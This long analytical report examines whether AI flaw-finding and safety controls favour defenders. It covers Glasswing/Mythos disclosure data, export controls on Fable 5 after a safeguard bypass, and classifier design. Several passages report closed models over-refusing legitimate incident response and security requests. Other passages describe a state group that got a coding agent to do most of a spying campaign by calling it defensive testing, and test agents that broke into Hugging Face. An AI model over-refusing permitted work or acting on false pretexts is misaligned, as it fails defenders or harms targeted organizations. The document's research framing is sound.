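Mosk compared 13 firms, the 12 launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He assumed that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate, so he attributed any extra growth among the Glasswing firms to access. Two checks make this assumption reasonable, though not certain. The groups' trends did not differ significantly before the partners got access, and he found no effect when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier.

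The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier 29. Their disclosures of high-impact flaws, which let an intruder do more damage, rose by about 150 percent. They also disclosed more flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so the increase wasn't limited to easy ones.

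Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, which changed almost nothing because few of them publish CVEs and the nine he could include contributed only 10 flaws. A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms that had not joined at the launch, including banks, chipmakers and security companies, made more difference.

| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
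|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already under attack when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The 40 percent figure is smaller partly because that comparison stops in May, before any of the 26 firms could have joined, and the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months. The 26 firms could also use good American AI models that Chinese firms could not, so the 120 percent figure probably includes some of the general gap between American and Chinese tools. Mosk describes his estimate as the effect of Mythos compared with the AI tools that Chinese firms had, not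 with no AI.

The firms' own security teams account for about a third of the increase. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own team had found, and afterwards it published 32. Reports from outsiders also rose, roughly tripling. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, so something else was also raising the count, possibly better public AI models.

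Researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies that never had Mythos.

The firms with access fixed the reported flaws that Mosk could track as quickly as before. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to companies and notes how long each fix takes. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But the records omit flaws that a company has found and not yet fixed or disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

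Attackers exploited a smaller share of disclosed flaws after the launch, but the number they exploited did not change. Mosk calls the evidence of a benefit to defenders "suggestive rather than established." Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 percent, within three months. If the firms disclose 470 more a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8 percent with no fall in the number exploited. The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in exploited flaws, though they do rule out a doubling.

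The result is still evidence against one common fear, that publishing thousands of flaws would give attackers thousands of new ways to attack. Researchers published demonstration exploits for the new flaws at about the usual rate, but there is no sign that attackers used the extra flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos found flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. If it did, Mosk expects the number of zero-days to fall later, because before the launch attackers had already largely prepared the ones they used between April and September.

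Mosk's study has limits that more data of the same kind would not remove. Anthropic picked the participants, which are among the world's largest software makers, and a flaw's public record does not show whether users installed the fix. Mosk also counts exploited flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against ten organizations counts the same as one used against ten thousand.

### Found but not fixed

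Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software and that it reports to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. The table compares the November figures with the May figures given in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
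|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, while the number still waiting tripled to 4,458. Some of those are recent reports or false alarms, so the backlog of real, overdue flaws is smaller.

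Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is more critical of the record. He counted the entries in a ledger that Anthropic publishes with the dashboard. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he found 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 marked as reported to maintainers, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that the number marked as fixed had grown by only 15 since September.

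The 217 understates the repairs. Patrick Cornelißen explains in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) that it counts only the flaws under one status in the ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw that maintainers have fixed, whether or not they answered Anthropic. Neither number includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Even on Anthropic's figure, maintainers had fixed only about one reported flaw in eight.

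The main constraint is the time people have to check the reports. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94 percent of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without that review, partly because some maintainers ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and was still assessing nine.

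A tool that produces many false alarms probably burdens defenders more than attackers. An attacker can drop a lead as soon as the exploit fails, but a maintainer who ignores a report risks leaving a real flaw unfixed. Exaggerated severity ratings cause similar trouble. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

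Other people are finding the same flaws. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. A duplicate may be harmless if somebody has already fixed the flaw. But if two defenders can find the same flaw within weeks, an attacker with a similar tool can find it too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason to allow less time for repairs. From January 2027, the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws, and 45 days for the rest. It will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

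VulnCheck tracked 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited two. Garrity sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, so it doesn't show whether Glasswing prevented many attacks or very few.

### Fixed but not installed

A fix protects only the people who install it. It can put everyone else in more danger, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Mosk cites earlier research showing that attacks become more frequent in the short run after a fix comes out.

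Murphy and Stone call organizations that neglect security "trailing-edge". They cite a British survey in which only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year.

This neglect can be rational for the company, since customers bear much of the harm when a thief steals their data. Cheaper attacks would make it riskier. Suppose attacking a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and brings in $2,000 on average, so nobody does it. If an AI system does most of the work and the cost falls to $500, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the clinic's computers are no weaker than before.

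AI can hurt such a clinic even if it helps Microsoft. When flaws are found faster, there are more updates to install, and attackers who can write exploits sooner leave less time to install them. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that matching what the best-defended companies do today would not be enough for these organizations. They expect firms to spend more on security mostly after suffering an attack.

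Their argument is a forecast, and Glasswing's results don't test it. The 13 firms in Mosk's study are at the opposite end of the range. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, took a median of one day to release fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws, both before and after the launch. Mosk's data don't show how long clinics took to install the fixes.

### A contest between AI agents

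One good reason for organizations to fix flaws slowly is that a hasty fix can break the system it is supposed to protect. Balassone and colleagues ran into this problem when they set AI agents against each other on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers.

In 23 matches of 15 minutes each, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team ran two agents at once, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the other team's computer and one to protect its own. Teams lost points if their services stopped working. The matches produced 46 attempts to attack and 46 to defend, and the result depended on what counted as a successful defense.

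| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: fixing a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: doing both and keeping every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest definition, defense succeeded almost twice as often as attack, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. By the stricter definitions, attackers did slightly better, but that gap could easily be chance. Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that AI inherently favors attackers. But it is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because under the middle definition the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

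A computer's owner might prefer to measure whether anybody got in. Attackers failed against 33 of the 46 computers, or 72 percent. That figure overstates how well the agents defended, because some attackers failed without meeting any resistance. A hospital would also care about keeping its services running, which the defending agents often failed to do.

The rules favored defenders in one respect, since they started with full control of their own computers while attackers had only an address. The 15-minute limit also made attacks that need several steps harder. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and far better models have appeared since. Some of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. The success rates therefore matter less than how much they changed with the definition.

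### After the head start

Glasswing's head start lasted about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a new Chinese model, can also build complete exploits on its own. Its developer, Zhipu AI, published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anybody with suitable computers can run it. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, warn that GLM-5.3 makes malicious hackers much more capable, though they grant that defenders can use it too.

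The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was less alarmed. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert pointed out on October 6, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used.

Access to the American models has changed as well. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals in October and created three tiers of access. Governments can also restrict access. In June, a US directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model worldwide.

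It seems fair to call AI flaw-finding defense-dominant for the 13 firms between April and September 2026. They had a better tool than attackers, owned the software they searched, and had engineers to repair it. Their advantage came partly from Anthropic's access rules, so the label may no longer hold now that attackers can download a similar tool. A large vendor might still have an advantage because it can search its code and fix flaws before release.

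The defense-dominant label is less certain for open-source projects, where maintainers have received far more reports than they have fixed. It is probably wrong for organizations that install updates months late, because better flaw-finding gives attackers more to use against them. Funders who want to help these defenders might do better to pay people to check reports and install fixes than to pay for a model that finds even more flaws.

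## Have controls on hacking tools and AI models separated attack from defense?

Controls on hacking tools and AI models have separated attack from defense only roughly, because attackers and defenders use much the same code and ask AI models much the same questions. The controls have worked better when they depended on who was using a tool and whether the owner of the target computer had agreed to its use.

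### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added tools for "intrusion software" to their control list. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they were reacting to growing sales of surveillance programs to oppressive governments, which used them to spy on dissidents. The concern was about who would benefit from the tools, but the negotiators had to turn it into a technical description that exporters could apply.

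Under their definition, intrusion software is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's other protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The states controlled the equipment, software and know-how for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, but the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains that they did not propose to control intrusion software itself. One advantage is that somebody who travels abroad with an infected phone does not become an exporter of spyware.

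Security researchers objected that the definition described their ordinary work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write an exploit that gets past a program's protections and runs outside code. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* notes that the definition covered many of the testers' tools. EFF, the civil-liberties group whose machine broke DES in 1998, argued that only the price distinguishes an academic demonstration from a zero-day for sale.

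The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule on May 20, 2015. According to its Federal Register notice (2015), many of these products already fell under export controls because they contained encryption or codebreaking functions. Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* describes the proposed licensing policy as fairly strict, with few exceptions. EFF complained that the proposal went further than both the Wassenaar requirements and the British version.

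Hundreds of comments followed. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language overbroad and vague, and predicted that it would damage American companies that defend computers. The Export Compliance Training Institute says some commenters imagined a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software but can't immediately share it.

Privacy International disagreed with some other civil-liberties groups. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) maintained that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. The wording gave some support to both sides. It did not cover finished exploits, but it did cover technology for developing intrusion software, which could include a researcher's explanation of how an exploit worked.

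The uncertainty caused problems before the United States adopted any controls. The Zero Day Initiative canceled its Pwn2Own contest at a November 2015 conference in Japan, citing the difficulty of getting licences in time. Researchers at Pwn2Own win prizes for demonstrating new exploits, and the organizers report the flaws to the software makers to fix. A rule aimed at spyware sellers had therefore disrupted an event that helps get software fixed.

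The Commerce Department dropped its proposal, and the United States renegotiated with its partners. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to an attack. They also narrowed the entry on software. The United States put its controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send most such tools to most countries without a licence. It excludes many sales to governments that worry American officials, and it does not cover exporters who have reason to know that the tool will be used on a computer without its owner's permission.

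These changes left the basic definition in place and added tests of purpose, customer and consent. Consent is probably the most useful test, because a penetration tester and a criminal may use identical software, but only the tester has a contract with the system's owner. The controls have also had some effect on the companies they were meant for. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the German spyware maker FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey's secret service without an export licence.

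### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had extensive safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

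The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that officials had heard the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits. If so, anyone could have had roughly the abilities that Anthropic was giving only to vetted partners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official as saying that the administration had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

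Anthropic gave a much milder account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic described the behavior as routine defensive work and argued that if recalling models over such narrow bypasses became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop.

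Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI." That supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass did. Officials may still have been right to worry about the next one, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of attacks.

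### The legal grounds and the retreat

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown reports that the letter relied on one power to temporarily control emerging technologies essential to national security and another to control exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter required a licence for every foreign person, including those working in Canada or at Anthropic's own offices.

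Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters were common in the chip trade but none had been so broad. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software on someone else's computers was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless judged the legal authority plausible but found the facts unclear.

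Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that an American customer with developers in Canada sued the government. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, some organizations that defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the safeguards.

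The government lifted the controls on June 30. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The most concrete change was a stricter filter on requests to Fable 5.

### How Anthropic sorts requests

Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. In its June post, Anthropic sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and the classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful ones. In a later post, it divides the ambiguous group in two.

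| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
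| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testing is legal and useful, but Anthropic blocks it because a request can't show "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company plans to keep blocking it in Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it has good reason to trust. Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do, such as testing whether an intruder could hide from antivirus software.

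Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will probably unblock only harmless requests inside the margin, which Anthropic believes is what happened in June. But the margin has a political drawback, because a bypass that only restores ordinary defensive work can look like a dangerous failure.

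The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often but didn't say by how much.

A classifier with a small error rate can still block many defenders because attackers send so few of the requests. Suppose a model gets 100,000 security requests in a day, and 100 come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of the attackers' requests and 5 percent of the others will stop 99 attackers' requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 99 requests would have done and whether the attackers could use another model.

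Companies can later adjust which requests they restrict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change to the separate biology classifier led Fable 5 to hand about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Many of the questions handed off before the change were about health or schoolwork.

### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.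 Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. Anthropic lists both incident response and log analysis as benign uses.

Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards, and one incident can't show how often this happens. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *CyberDualEval*. They built 430 tasks from known software flaws. For each one, they asked ten models to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw exists), and write a full exploit. They counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Three security experts scored the proofs of concept from 1 to 4 by how close each would bring an attacker to a working attack, and scores of 3 or 4 counted as risky.

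Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. These five refused every proof of concept, even the lower-risk ones, and some explanations, from 5 of 430 for GPT-6 Astra to nearly half for Opus 5.5. The other two closed models sorted the proofs of concept poorly. Opus 4.8, for example, refused 93 percent of the lower-risk ones but only 76 percent of the higher-risk ones. No model did better overall than a rule that allows all explanations and refuses everything else.

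Developers' filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests and succeeded on about 60 percent of the risky requests that Saebo and colleagues could check. The safeguards on closed models therefore do little to stop attackers willing to use open ones, but they restrict defenders who rely on closed models.

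Two experts in the study gave a proof of concept the same score only 52.5 percent of the time, but they put it on the same side of the line between safe and risky 82 percent of the time. Random guessing in the same proportions as the final labels would have put them on the same side about 54 percent of the time. The scores do seem to measure real risk. One model turned 15 of the 27 riskiest flaws into working exploits without help, and 26 when Saebo and colleagues gave it the proof of concept. So trained people can separate attack from defense moderately well for a narrow, well-defined task, but they disagree on about one case in six.

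### Claims to be a defender

Telling a model that security work is legitimate can make it refuse more often, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They analyzed 2,390 conversations from a college competition in which students protect computers from professional hackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, all of which were legitimate. The refusal rate was 21.8 percent for requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent for those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of authorization from the first group, its refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent.

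Those were 2024 models, but Saebo and colleagues saw a similar effect in the much newer Opus 5.5. In a smaller test, it accepted 53 percent of the safe requests, but between 37 and 51 percent when the user added an explanation such as being on a security team. The same explanations made GPT-5.6 Terra accept more of the risky requests.

There is reason to distrust users who tell an AI model that their hacking is defensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the company's coding agent that the work was defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

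Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction and carried out the same actions with another. They therefore propose ignoring what users say about their purposes and judging a request by how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the request would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This would make decisions more consistent, but an attacker and a defender who send the same request would still get the same answer.

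Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorization into account. The two proposals are compatible if somebody checks the authorization outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does this by vetting security professionals and giving them access with fewer blocks. It works less well for a company that hasn't applied and discovers an intruder over a weekend. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

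### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious the June bypass was. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
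| Breadth | Works for one narrow purpose | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak scores zero overall. Assessors can raise the final level but can't lower it.

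The June bypass would probably score zero on this scale, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic therefore had a stake in making capability gain the deciding criterion. But the idea predates the dispute, since the Commerce Department was already considering in the 1990s whether foreign suppliers could replace an American export.

A jailbreak's score can change even if the model's behavior doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Comparing each model with the tools of its day can also hide gradual change. If every new model is 10 percent more capable than the last, no single release looks like a large jump, but after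 ten releases the gain is about 160 percent.

### Is Mythos the new PGP?

In June 2026 TechCrunch compared the fight over Mythos with the government's pursuit of PGP, Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, in the 1990s. The two cases are closely alike in some ways. In both, officials applied export law to a general-purpose tool because of what foreigners might do with it, and they treated sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The restrictions also affected Americans, who often got the weaker version of Netscape's browser in the 1990s and lost access to Fable 5 in June.

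Critics made similar arguments about foreign competition. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes critics who said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

A good cipher, like those in PGP, is harder to break than to use no matter how many people have it. But a tool that finds flaws, like Mythos, helps whoever acts on them first, so limiting access for a few months can protect people if defenders use the time to fix them. The case for a temporary restriction is therefore stronger for Mythos than it was for PGP.

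A restriction on Mythos is also much easier to enforce. Copies of PGP were on computers around the world, and neither Zimmermann nor the government could recall them. Mythos and Fable run on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so they could be disabled within hours of a single letter, and the government could reverse its decision 18 days later. Zimmermann could not tell who was using PGP, but Anthropic can watch for misuse, which is partly why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. It can also change its safeguards after release.

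This control can leave customers without a tool overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without leading AI companies now depend on foreign models that another government can withdraw within days. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders were now wary of relying on hosted models. Some may turn to models they can download, which such an order cannot take away.

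Those downloadable models resemble PGP more closely. On July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers ran it on a 32-step simulated attack like the one Mythos Preview had faced. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

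Kimi K3 is still much harder to run than PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a government or a criminal group that can rent the hardware. Once they have the weights, neither Moonshot nor any government can take them back.

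## Can alignment, interpretability and chip verification be called defensive?

Alignment, interpretability and chip verification can fairly be called defensive against some dangers. They mostly strengthen whoever already controls an AI model or the hardware it runs on, which helps against a faulty model or a chip smuggler but can make things worse when the person in control is the danger.

The classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 are meant to stop strangers from misusing it, whereas alignment is meant to keep a model from doing things its own developer doesn't want. Alignment may involve no attacker, which makes it a little like fire safety. But a capable model might learn to get around its overseers, much as a burglar learns to get around locks.

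### Safer models or better products?

A language model that has only learned to continue internet text makes a poor assistant, since it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. Developers usually fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People repeatedly pick the better of two answers from the model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The same process can teach a model to explain a tax form clearly and to refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

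Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 because he thought more ambitious alignment methods would depend on it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and analysts estimated it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Some people who worried about AI concluded that safety researchers had helped start a race.

Christiano defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers learn more about how a safety method fails by building it than by reasoning about it, and that many harder methods use the same parts. He also argued that withholding RLHF would have hidden how capable models already were and made later progress more abrupt. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

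Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of that, which Christiano could accept. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

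They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. OpenAI had two closely related models, one trained on highly rated answers and one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it gave a convenient chat window to people who hadn't noticed how good the models had become. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, while another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew which explanation was right.

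One commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm from the extra speed has to be weighed against the benefits.

Both sides accepted that RLHF makes models more useful, as you would expect from a method that trains them to give answers people like. The claim about overall risk is much harder to judge, because that requires knowing how AI would have developed without RLHF. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as automatic progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to justify each project by the failure it would address.

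### The same methods in a censor's hands

If alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions and values its developers choose, whether it is defensive depends largely on who tells the developers what to choose. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that a censor can use every major alignment method. They group the methods by the stage at which developers apply them.

| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship | Difficulty | Depth of the change |
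|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remove private details and unsafe websites | Remove historical events | Very costly, because the developer must train the model again | The model never learns the material |
| Training afterwards, such as RLHF | Refuse to help with weapons | Refuse political questions | Moderate | Lasting, but more training can undo it |
| Controls while the model runs, such as hidden instructions and filters | Block a dangerous answer | Block an embarrassing answer | Cheap and quick | Superficial |

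People who doubt that alignment is defensive find their best evidence in China, where rules issued in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values." The internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to refuse concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. A company could use the same procedure with a different list of prompts to make its model refuse to explain nerve gas.

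Censorship happens at the other stages too. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Censored text also affects models whose developers did not intend to censor. Researchers have found that Western models withhold more when people question them in Simplified Chinese, because they learned from Chinese text that was already censored.

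Ball and Hackemann also see the problem outside governments. They cite Elon Musk's changes to the hidden instructions for Grok, his company's model. The changes were meant to bring Grok's answers closer to his political views, and some also led it to praise Hitler.

Ball and Hackemann separate misuse from ordinary alignment by counting a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as free expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users. Both tests depend on a claim about who gains. Ball and Hackemann admit that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places, and that their own background influences where they would draw it.

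Ball and Hackemann consider several objections. A government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China does, and courts in democracies can restrain both officials and companies. Some libertarians would go further and stop alignment research. They see jailbreaks as a kind of insurance, like the software people use to get around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject this view because unaligned models have already harmed people and could help criminals. They prefer outside audits, public tests for censorship, and enough competing models that users can switch.

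The Chinese evidence shows that censors use these methods, but not how much alignment research has helped them. China was filtering websites by keyword long before RLHF existed. But keyword lists work poorly on a chatbot, which can discuss a forbidden subject in words that aren't on the list. Training the model to avoid the subject itself probably removes that obstacle.

### Does obedience make misuse easier?

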